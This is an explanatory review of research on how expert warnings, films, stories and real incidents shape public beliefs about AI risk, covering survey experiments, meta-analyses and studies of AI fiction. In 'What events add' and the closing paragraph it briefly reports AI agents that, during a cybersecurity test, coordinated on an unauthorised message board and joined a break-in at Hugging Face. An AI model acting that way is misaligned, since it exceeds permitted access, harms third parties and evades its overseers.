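The Observatory attributes much of the difference to trust. Over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with roughly 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in content. The Fox News video showed the White House responding to other people's concerns, and the two *Time* articles differed by 7 points in their effect on the estimate. With 50 people per item, some of these gaps are probably due to chance.

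The first round's results also cast doubt on how much a famous name adds to a warning. A CNN clip whose headline quoted Stephen Hawking did unusually well, and one reader of Otto's summary credited Hawking's reputation. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects.

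Support for a pause in AI development also rose among the April participants. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share who wanted laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to enforce a pause rose from 22% to 35%. Peter Wildeford warned in a comment that Prolific's participants were unusually liberal and educated, and that the Observatory had not weighted its samples to match the population.

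### Reading about severe dangers

Researchers in New York and Boston tested written warnings on people who had used newer AI systems. Their study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), mainly examined whether describing AI in human terms, such as "thinking", changes opinion. Such language made little or no difference among 718 people who read neutral articles. To check that a single sitting could change views at all, the researchers gave another 100 people excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and kept the 97 who passed a reading test.

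Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which express how many times better one hypothesis predicts the answers than another. People became more negative about whether AI is good for society, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, with a factor of 37. The evidence favoured little or no change in views on AI replacing workers and on how much responsibility users and developers bear when AI causes harm. It was inconclusive on whether the fear that humans will lose control of AI changed.

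The questions may explain why articles about catastrophe changed people's general opinion of AI but did not clearly change their fear of losing control. Participants answered the same question about AI's effect on society before and after reading, but Hou and colleagues changed the questions about loss of control and safety testing to avoid repetition. One of their statements was that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. If the later statements about control were harder to agree with, they could have hidden a rise in fear. Harder questions about safety testing could also account for some of the lost confidence.

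Hou and colleagues randomly assigned people to the articles, but they tested the warning's effect by comparing the same people before and after reading it, rather than with readers of the neutral articles. A very large Bayes factor makes chance an unlikely explanation for the change, but it doesn't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of spending half an hour on a survey about AI.

### Warnings with a comparison group

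A one-sentence warning does little to change support for developing AI. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, told some respondents that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of those, 55% supported its development, compared with 58% of people who read no such message and 59% of those who read about its benefits.

Longer warnings have larger effects. In a national survey experiment in May 2024, 877 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the harm AI could do to jobs, health care, public safety and education, while 1,330 read only a definition of AI. The warning lowered expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and an article about AI's benefits raised them by 0.40. The warning also lowered, by 0.22 points, people's belief that science solves problems instead of creating new ones, so a successful warning may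 reduce trust in the next expert. The researchers excluded anyone who spent under 30 seconds on an article but had no matching rule for the comparison group, so article readers may have been more attentive. The warning named no expert and dealt with immediate harms.

The best-designed test in this group on extinction and other large-scale dangers is Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a comparison group or to read an article that was frightening, hopeful about ways to reduce the risk, or a mixture of the two. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers calling the existential risk extremely high, against 2% of the comparison group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most, but readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, and this lower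 credibility partly offset its effect on perceived risk.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful article increased it at least as much as the frightening one. Johanna attributes this partly to the hopeful article's readers being more confident that regulation would work. This explanation is tentative because readers' emotions and trust in the article were not randomly assigned, and the study used only one article of each kind, so the articles may have differed in other ways. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

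### How far, for how long, and who

Warnings raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 6 or 7 points within an hour at Harvard and in the Observatory's first round. If the standard deviation were 25 points, that would be a d of about 0.25. Neither study had a comparison group, so the warnings may have caused only part of the rise. Warnings change support for regulation less than they change beliefs about AI. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the unfavourable texts lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 29 points and raised support for regulating AI companies by 5, on scales of the same length. The May 2024 warning raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on expectations. Many people already wanted regulation, which left less room for a rise. Warnings about extinction don't seem to distract people from immediate harms,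 according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

Much less is known about how long the changes last. Kestin and Soares, Hou and colleagues, and the Observatory all asked their final questions at the end of the session. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but the Observatory acknowledged in its second report that it had studied only short-term effects. A follow-up a month after the Harvard event could have tested whether people who followed the argument kept more of the change than people who trusted the expert's reputation.

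The Existential Risk Observatory has since asked new samples of about 300 Americans to name three likely causes of extinction. The share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Respondents were shown nothing beforehand, so the rise is more than the passing effect of a video. Experts may have contributed, but so may ChatGPT, news of AI systems misbehaving and people's own use of the technology.

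At Harvard, people who were new to the subject changed their views most. In the Observatory's first round, estimates rose by about 4 points more among women than among men, and by 3 points more among people with a bachelor's degree than among others. A growing share of Americans already connect AI with extinction, so a warning now reaches fewer newcomers than in 2022. Repeating the same arguments should therefore have a smaller average effect, unless the speaker has something new to tell people who have heard them before.

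## Fiction, expert argument and real events compared

In separate studies, stories and expert warnings seem to change beliefs by similar amounts. The average story in the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations, and the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied moved estimates of AI risk by roughly 0.25. But most of the stories were about health or prejudice, and the study of the talk had no comparison group, so these figures don't show which influence is stronger.

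Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares fiction with expert argument by randomly assigning members of the public to watch a film about dangerous AI or listen to an expert's warning, then asking everyone the same questions. Wilson came closest with four short texts, one of them a story, but he had too few readers to rule out chance. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with narrower audiences or on other subjects.

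### Specialists, legislators and dystopian films

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- an argument by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, about the difficulty of giving AI the right goals
- part of an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which warns mainly about other technologies
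- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a vivid account of the near future
- a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention extinction and served as the baseline

Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, and Field found no reliable difference between the passages. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the *Wired* article drew similar responses. Participants rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. One participant objected that the reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

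Field suggests that specialists have settled views of AI that they find hard to revise. This may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Aschenbrenner's scenario could have been more persuasive than Russell's argument by as much as an average story is compared with no message, and Field would probably have missed it.

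AI specialists are also a poor guide to the public. Before reading anything, 77% of Field's participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. All four of Field's passages were non-fiction. Aschenbrenner wrote his scenario as a forecast, so the experiment compared vivid expert writing with sober expert writing.

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest contained only basic information. Stories and expert information drew similar levels of engagement, such as clicks on links, and both drew more than the basic emails. The legislators were free to ignore the emails, so the test was closer to real life than most. But clicks don't show whether the emails changed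 anyone's beliefs, since a legislator may click on a link because she doubts the email's claims.

In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories didn't reduce people's trust in government or their sense that they could influence politics, though many critics had assumed they would. In one experiment, people who watched clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which a teenager defies a brutal government, became more willing to justify political violence, but people who watched news footage of real protests in Thailand didn't.

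This experiment is the best evidence that fiction can have more influence than fact, but the fictional clips and the real footage also differed in other ways. American viewers knew who the heroine was and why she was fighting, but few would have known much about Thai politics. The experiment also measured what people think is justified, which a story can change by showing an injustice. Whether AI will escape human control is a question of fact, and people may be less willing to take the answer from a film.

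### The same message as a story or as facts

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward. The researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short text about an AI risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or chemical weapons designed by AI. One version of each text followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every text raised concern, and the version with a single victim raised it by 0.06 points more, a difference of at most about 0.1 standard deviations.

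Readers found the texts about a single victim more vivid, and in the researchers' statistical model vividness accounted for about two-thirds of the small difference. The most compelling text was about one victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. This was the only invented case, and the others came from news reports, so being hypothetical didn't seem to weaken it. But nobody in the study read an unrelated text or heard from a named expert, so the results can't show how a story compares with a scientist's warning.

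Meta-analyses covering many subjects have compared stories with other ways of presenting the same content. The table shows the advantage of stories over non-story messages in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. The follow-ups took place two months later on average.

| Outcome | Rahmani and colleagues | Oschatz and Marker, straight afterwards | Oschatz and Marker, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
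| Beliefs | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behaviour | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) | no estimate | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |

Estimates of a disaster's likelihood belong in the first row, where stories had almost no advantage over other messages immediately afterwards and no reliable advantage later. Stories did somewhat better at changing how people felt about a subject and what they intended to do about it. Rahmani and colleagues found no studies that compared stories with other messages on the priority people give an issue.

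Stories had even less of an advantage when they were fictional. Oschatz and Marker analyzed fictional and true stories separately and found that fictional stories had an advantage over non-story messages of 0.07 immediately and 0.08 later, neither clearly different from zero. For true stories, the advantage was 0.09 immediately and 0.11 later.

Other reviews have compared stories with statistics, and they disagree. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis for designers of health campaigns, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. It suggests that people judge facts mainly by thinking and decide what to do partly by feeling. But Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories increased both people's perception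 of environmental risks and their intention to act. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended on the circumstances and was stronger when the figures were local. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and also found mixed results when stories were compared with statistics, although stories were more persuasive than the other kinds of message they were compared with.

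Emotional involvement may explain some of the disagreement. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when the threat was severe, concerned health or affected the audience personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild or fell on other people. The extinction risk from AI is hard to classify, because the threat is as severe as any and would affect everybody, but many people regard it as remote. If the pattern applies to AI, stories should work best on people who already feel that the danger concerns them, and statistics on those who don't.

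It is also unclear whether film has an advantage over print. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found that audio and video stories had a significant effect and printed ones did not. Choi and colleagues found that video strengthened the effect of stories on risk perception. But in the studies that Oschatz and Marker reviewed, the immediate advantage over non-story messages was larger for printed stories (0.23) than for audio and video stories (0.08), although that difference could be due to chance.

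### Why one comparison proves little

Even a reliable average wouldn't tell us which message will be more persuasive in a particular case. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies of choices such as story or non-story. Stories were more persuasive on average, by r = 0.067, or a d of about 0.13. The prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study should fall 95% of the time, ran from a d of about −0.2 (clearly favouring the non-story message) to almost 0.5. If the true differences follow a bell curve, the non-story message is actually more persuasive in about a fifth of pairs.

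Only two of the 30 choices had a prediction interval entirely above zero, and one of them was giving more evidence instead of less, with an effect size of about d = 0.46. This favours experts, who usually have more evidence to offer than screenwriters. But the advantage may be smaller if the audience has already heard the evidence or stops listening after a minute.

O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn that a small difference between two messages' effects doesn't mean the messages don't work. If a film raised people's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 8 points and an expert's talk raised it by 6, the difference would be only 2 points, but both would have had a considerable effect.

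Most of these studies compare two ways of delivering the same message, and the meta-analyses suggest that putting a warning into a story adds little to its effect on beliefs. But *The Terminator* and Geoffrey Hinton deliver different messages. The film shows a military network that turns on humanity, whereas Hinton gives reasons to expect that people could lose control of systems they are building now. If films and experts differ greatly in influence, the cause is more likely to be what they tell people, how much people trust them, or how many people they reach.

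### What events add

In 2019, Neri and Cozman argued that experts shape public perceptions of AI risk, and that awareness of threats such as extinction may come more from experts' statements than from actual incidents. Brauner and colleagues cite this argument in their study. It was easy to accept in 2019 because there had been few incidents to learn from, but there were many more by 2026.

That July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

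The share of Americans who name AI as a likely cause of extinction also rose sharply in 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The table shows how fast it rose between surveys.

| Survey | Named AI | Average rise since the last survey, points per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 1.25 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 0.25 |
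| December 2025 | 24% | 0.45 |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | at least 0.8 |

The Observatory's author thinks the latest rise may be due to faster progress in AI, what he calls the "rogue AI summer", and the media coverage of both. He compares its speed with the rise after ChatGPT's launch. The increase from 24% to 34% is unlikely to be chance, but with only about 300 people in each survey, the true increase could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The title claims too much. The 34% comes from Prolific's paid participants, and the author doesn't find it very meaningful, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and others contradict themselves.

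The Observatory's series is also a poor guide to where awareness comes from, because it counts "robots" and "computers" as AI. A person who has just read METR's report and a person remembering *The Terminator* are both counted as aware.

As with Pew's figures on concern, a time series can't show how much each possible cause contributed. Between the last two surveys, AI systems improved, agents misbehaved, experts commented on the misbehaviour, and news outlets covered all of it. The influences also depend on one another. Most people heard about the break-in from journalists, who quoted experts, and some will have recognised the plot from a film. Without decades of fiction about rebellious machines, the same incident might have seemed a matter for computer security specialists.

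In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race was almost the same in spring 2026 as in April 2023, while the Observatory's figure for awareness doubled over much the same period. The two organisations survey different kinds of people, but the contrast is what we would expect if news made the idea of AI causing extinction easier to recall without making people more worried. YouGov's latest poll took place before the break-in, so it can't show whether worry rose afterwards.

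If a major incident became public during a survey, researchers could learn more by comparing people who answered in the week before the news with people who answered in the week after. Slow changes, such as improving chatbots, would hardly affect a comparison over two weeks. The comparison still couldn't separate the effect of the incident from the effects of the coverage and expert comment that followed, and it would mislead if different kinds of people tended to answer early and late.

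Personal use of AI is harder to study because people choose whether to use it. Researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users to use a chatbot for a month and then compare the two halves' beliefs about AI risk. But someone who learns that a chatbot writes good letters and invents references has learned little about whether more capable systems might escape control.

### What a decisive experiment would need

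To settle the question, an experiment would need to randomly assign adults from the general public to one of four programmes of about the same length: a film about dangerous AI, an expert's warning, a drama written to convey the expert's argument, or something unrelated. Comparing the drama with the warning would show how much the story form matters when the content is the same. Everyone would answer separate questions about probability, worry, salience and policy afterwards, and again a month later.

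The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Since stories are ahead of other messages by about d = 0.13 on average, the experiment should be able to detect d = 0.1, which is 2.5 percentage points if estimates have a standard deviation of 25. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 1,568.

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Four groups would need 6,272 people. If a quarter of recruits didn't return for the second questionnaire, the researchers would have to recruit about 8,400. By the same formula, Wilson's groups of 25 could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 or more.

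Asking everyone the same questions a week or two beforehand would reduce the number of participants needed. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.64, as they did for one question in the Annenberg panel, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces that number to about 930 per group. The researchers would have to hide the questions about AI among others so that participants didn't guess the study's purpose.

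The experiment would also need several films and several experts. O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures imply that the true difference between a story and a non-story message varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 0.17, larger than the average difference of 0.13. A study of one film and one talk would therefore measure the difference only for that pair, however many people took part. With eight of each, the uncertainty from this source would fall to about 0.06.

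People would also need some freedom to decline. Researchers could ask everyone which programme they would prefer, then let a randomly chosen half watch their choice and assign the rest to a programme at random. The stated preferences would show who would choose to watch a film. Among the people assigned a programme, researchers could then compare the film's effect on those who would have picked it with its effect on those who wouldn't.

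### Reach

A message that persuades each viewer only a little can change the average opinion of a country more than a persuasive one that few people see. The average change across the population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average change among them. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a film reaches 30% of adults and raises their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 points, while an interview with an expert reaches 3% and raises theirs by 6. The contributions are

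film: 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 points
interview: 0.03 × 6 = 0.18 points.

The film changes each viewer's estimate a third as much as the interview does, but it changes the national average more than three times as much. A serious incident that reached 70% of adults through the news and raised their estimates by 1 point would raise the national average by 0.7 points, slightly more than the film does.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. A reach of 30% is generous for a single film, since only about one American adult in ten saw *The Day After Tomorrow* in a cinema. At a reach of 10%, the film would add 0.2 points, barely more than the interview. If the audience were also mostly science fiction fans who had seen the idea many times, and their beliefs moved by only half a point, the film would add 0.05 points. The interview's reach is also uncertain, because other outlets may repeat a striking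 warning, as they did with the 2023 statement.

Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main advantage of stories is their reach. They note that participants in several studies enjoyed stories more than factual messages with the same content. For example, people who watched a drama about detecting cervical cancer found it more interesting than a factual film on the subject. But people who enjoy a story that a researcher shows them might not choose it over everything else they could do in their free time.

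The average also doesn't show who changed their minds. If the 3% who saw the interview included many legislators and journalists, the interview could affect policy more than the film did. The film might also make people curious enough to click on the interview, in which case part of the interview's effect would be due to the film.

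## Which AI dangers people can picture, and which they overlook

A film can make millions of people familiar with the danger it shows, but not with others. The best-known films about AI feature robots and military computers that turn on the people who built them. Someone whose picture of AI comes from these films might easily imagine a machine uprising but struggle to imagine a bank's software unfairly refusing thousands of loans. Whether this happens depends on what AI fiction contains and how audiences respond to it.

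### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and found four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear: a life without work (ease) and becoming redundant (obsolescence); machines that satisfy our desires (gratification) and people losing interest in one another as a result (alienation); a much longer life (immortality) and losing oneself to get it (inhumanity); and using AI to gain power over others (dominance) and the AI turning on its owners (uprising). Whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on control. For example, a robot army gives its owners dominance as long as it obeys them, but if it stops obeying, the result is an uprising.

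Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, then tested how familiar these ideas were in a survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Those who had heard of AI read one statement for each hope and fear, in random order. They said whether they had come across each idea before, and rated from 1 to 10 how exciting or concerning it was and how likely it was to come true. The table counts only answers on the three points at the relevant end of each scale.

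| Hope or fear | What the statement described | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Computers do more of our daily tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | We prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
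| Immortality | AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

An AI uprising, the plot of *The Terminator*, was the third most familiar idea, behind two about everyday work. Nearly twice as many people thought an uprising likely (30%) as unlikely (16%). But the statement they were given was only that "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", and someone thinking of chess or share trading could agree without expecting a war. The figures for obsolescence and alienation are also hard to separate, because the researchers accidentally mentioned relationships in both statements.

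Before showing these statements, Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, and only 14 people mentioned fiction. The researchers suggest that people who think of AI as robots may worry about armed machines and overlook biased algorithms. A survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, offers some support. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports that Britons found AI in household devices and cars scarier than AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. This may have little to do with films, though, because a car can run anybody over, while most people probably don't expect police software to pick them out.

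### What films and books show most often

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) examines how films portray AI, using the synopses of 113 films. Software grouped passages with similar vocabulary, and the researchers then named the groups. The largest group, "antagonist", made up 27% of the classified text and was dominated by the *Terminator* films. The next, "support" (22%), was mostly *Star Wars*, in which machines fight alongside people. The smallest, "institution" (8%), was about computers in government and the military.

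These percentages describe the text of synopses, so films with longer synopses count for more. The software also responds to the words of an action scene. The most typical words in the antagonist group included "grab", "door", "gun" and "truck", which would be typical of a film about bank robbers too. The results show that AI fiction contains plenty of fighting, but they are a weak measure of how often the AI is to blame.

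Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, classified 157 films by their endings. AI wins irreversibly in 20, becomes dangerous but is stopped in 81, and causes no catastrophe on a scale that would end humanity in the other 56. These figures are rough, because Boyd runs a fan site and classified the films himself, and his article also gives the total as 61. Humans win in about four-fifths of the films where AI is a serious threat. Someone who has watched many of these films has repeatedly seen machines nearly destroy the world, and has usually seen a hero stop them. This could make the danger easy to picture but the permanent loss of control hard to take seriously. Neither Boyd's count nor any of the experiments on films about AI tests this effect.

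AIs in books are often friendlier than those in films. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022), science fiction critics and a writer chose 115 fictional AIs, 93 of them from novels. Statistical clustering sorted these into four types: 46 humanlike characters, 26 "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles, 25 AIs that run infrastructure, and 18 simpler machines. On a scale of friendliness to humans from 0 to 1, the humanlike characters averaged 0.84, the infrastructure AIs (which include Skynet) 0.82, the simpler machines 0.58 and the buddies 0.56. The experts chose influential or unusual works, so the list doesn't represent everything people read, but it suggests that a person's picture of AI depends on whether it comes from films or books.

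Even in AI films, threat is only one of the main plots. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) describes a Swiss study that found stories about liberation and about relationships between people and machines, as well as threat, in Western AI films from the 1970s to the 2010s.

### Dangers that seldom drive the plot

Critics say that fiction neglects the harm from AI's biased decisions, the power AI gives its owners, and the possibility that people will gradually hand over control. None of these counts has a category for such dangers, so the evidence comes mostly from interpreting well-known examples.

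Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, distinguish "strong AI narratives", about machines with human or superhuman abilities, from "weak AI narratives", about the limited systems people already use. They argue that the strong kind dominates science fiction. Their exceptions include *Kimi* (2022), a thriller about voice assistants and surveillance, and many episodes of *Black Mirror*. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, reads *Minority Report* (2002) as a warning about faulty predictive policing. The example is awkward because the film's predictions come from three psychics, not a computer.

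A biased hiring program is hard to dramatize. Its harm is spread across thousands of small decisions, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, so there is no scene in which anyone confronts it. A writer can get around this by following one victim, as Tabi Ward's team did with biased facial recognition.

Concentrated power appears more often, but usually in the background. In *Metropolis* (1927), a ruling class uses a robot to manipulate the workers. In *Blade Runner* (1982), a giant corporation makes artificial people, called replicants, for dangerous jobs. Peiro and colleagues note that the film shows capitalism everywhere without making it the main subject. The plot is the hunt for runaway replicants, which is probably what most viewers remember.

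Films also tend to skip the gradual part of losing control. In *Wall-E*, people have become so dependent on machines that they hardly move, but the film begins long after this has happened, so viewers don't see the many convenient choices that led to it.

Harm without malice is more common in fiction than critics suggest. The computer in *WarGames* (1983) doesn't hate anybody and treats nuclear war as a game to win, while the computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) concludes that it must rule humanity to keep the peace. Osawa and colleagues found that the simpler machines in their collection often damage society because they are inflexible, and that some "buddy" machines run out of control when human orders create a dilemma. People may overlook this kind of harm because they remember other parts of the stories. The danger in *The Terminator* comes from a computer network, but the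 film's lasting image is an armed machine with a man's face.

### Stories from Japan

Most of these examples are American. American films took 69% of the European market and 92.5% of their home market, according to a 2020 industry report cited by Peiro and colleagues. China and India sold the most cinema tickets, but their films were mostly shown domestically, so counts of internationally known films are a poor guide to what Chinese or Indian audiences see.

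Osawa and colleagues included 55 Japanese works and 52 American ones, which makes Japan a useful comparison. Japan's best-known fictional robot is the friendly boy in *Astro Boy*. Some of the Japanese works also deal with dangers Hollywood tends to leave out. In *Yukikaze*, a pilot works with an AI combat aircraft and comes to accept its decisions. In *Beatless*, AI runs society's infrastructure, predicts what people will do, and influences them through a humanlike robot, which raises the question of who is responsible for the AI's decisions. *Voice Net*, from 1970, depicts a service much like the internet, run by an AI on the telephone network.

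Attitudes also differ between countries. Cave and colleagues report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having an AI as a friend, an idea that concerned nearly three times as many Britons as it excited. Stories such as *Astro Boy* could be a cause of this difference or a result of it, since a culture at ease with robots would be more likely to write friendly ones. Evidence that the stories themselves differ is also limited. Osawa and colleagues scored types of AI rather than countries, drew their experts from a Japanese writers' association, and warn that their results may reflect a Japanese point of view. American science fiction is also very influential in Japan.

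### Sixty interviews in Budapest

Counting plots doesn't show which ones people can recall or how they interpret them. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded science and technology students and anyone working in IT. Only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction.

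The researchers asked the students to imagine a very bad future with robots and AI, and a very good one, whether or not either was likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen. Asking only how likely an uprising is would not distinguish people who have never pictured one from people who can describe it in detail but don't believe it will happen.

Students easily described bad futures, such as wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, often by naming a film. About a third used a title as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight students said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it. Some knew the plots from jokes and conversations, and one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced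 by it."

Students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country more secure. The most common theme was ease, with robots doing the cooking and cleaning in a world otherwise much like the present. Only a few students mentioned hopeful science fiction, such as *Her* or parts of *Star Wars*. More than half said that the bad future was easier to describe, and one said that a story where everyone is happy has less potential for drama. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. They argue that the gap matters politically, because people who can't describe a future they want will find it hard to demand one.

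Most students didn't expect the disasters they could picture. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic, while most of the rest saw some truth in it that films had exaggerated. They thought the very bad futures were only partly feasible and typically 100 to 200 years away, but accepted that milder versions of the same problems could be real. The students seem to have corrected for the availability heuristic, the tendency to think a danger more likely when it is easy to imagine, perhaps because they knew where their images came from. One said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* were her first thoughts, but that on reflection she didn't expect anything like them.

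A few students found the films' portrayal of AI so negative that they came to view AI more favourably, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. The interviews can't show how common this is, but it might help explain why frequent viewers of science fiction aren't much more afraid of AI than other people.

The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the new systems made science fiction more believable, while others thought that using them showed how much it exaggerated. The groups were made up of different students, so part of the change may reflect who took part. Still, the change suggests that personal experience can make people aware of dangers that fiction leaves out.

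The sample was small, young, educated and from one city, and Vicsek and Pinter don't generalise from it statistically. They point out that younger and better educated people may fear AI less than others do. The questions may also have encouraged the students to think of films, since they covered "robots and artificial intelligence", futures 50 to 100 years away and the worst that robots could do. By contrast, the 14 people in Britain who mentioned fiction had only been asked to say what AI is.

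Films may not be why people find bad AI futures easier to describe than good ones. Most people could describe a disastrous wedding in more detail than a pleasant one, and the same may be true of futures. Researchers could test this by asking people to describe good and bad futures involving a technology that few films cover, such as new kinds of battery. If the bad futures were again much easier to describe, science fiction would be a less likely cause.

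Placing the danger 100 to 200 years away may not be typical either. In the British survey, 20% to 23% of each age group thought computers becoming more powerful than humans would affect them personally in their lifetime. In the Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 15%. People who place film plots in the distant future may well expect a less dramatic version of the danger much sooner.

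### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Films and warnings about machine uprisings may distract people from the harm AI is already doing. A *Nature* editorial in 2023 told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how society handles extreme risks, quotes the editorial and disputes it. Some experts share the editors' worry. One expert interviewed by Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2024) for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid thought experiments of writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. Bory and colleagues want stories about existing systems to be at the centre of public debate.

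The two kinds of story were easier to tell apart in 2024 than they are now. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, existing systems did something that until recently would have belonged in a strong AI narrative.

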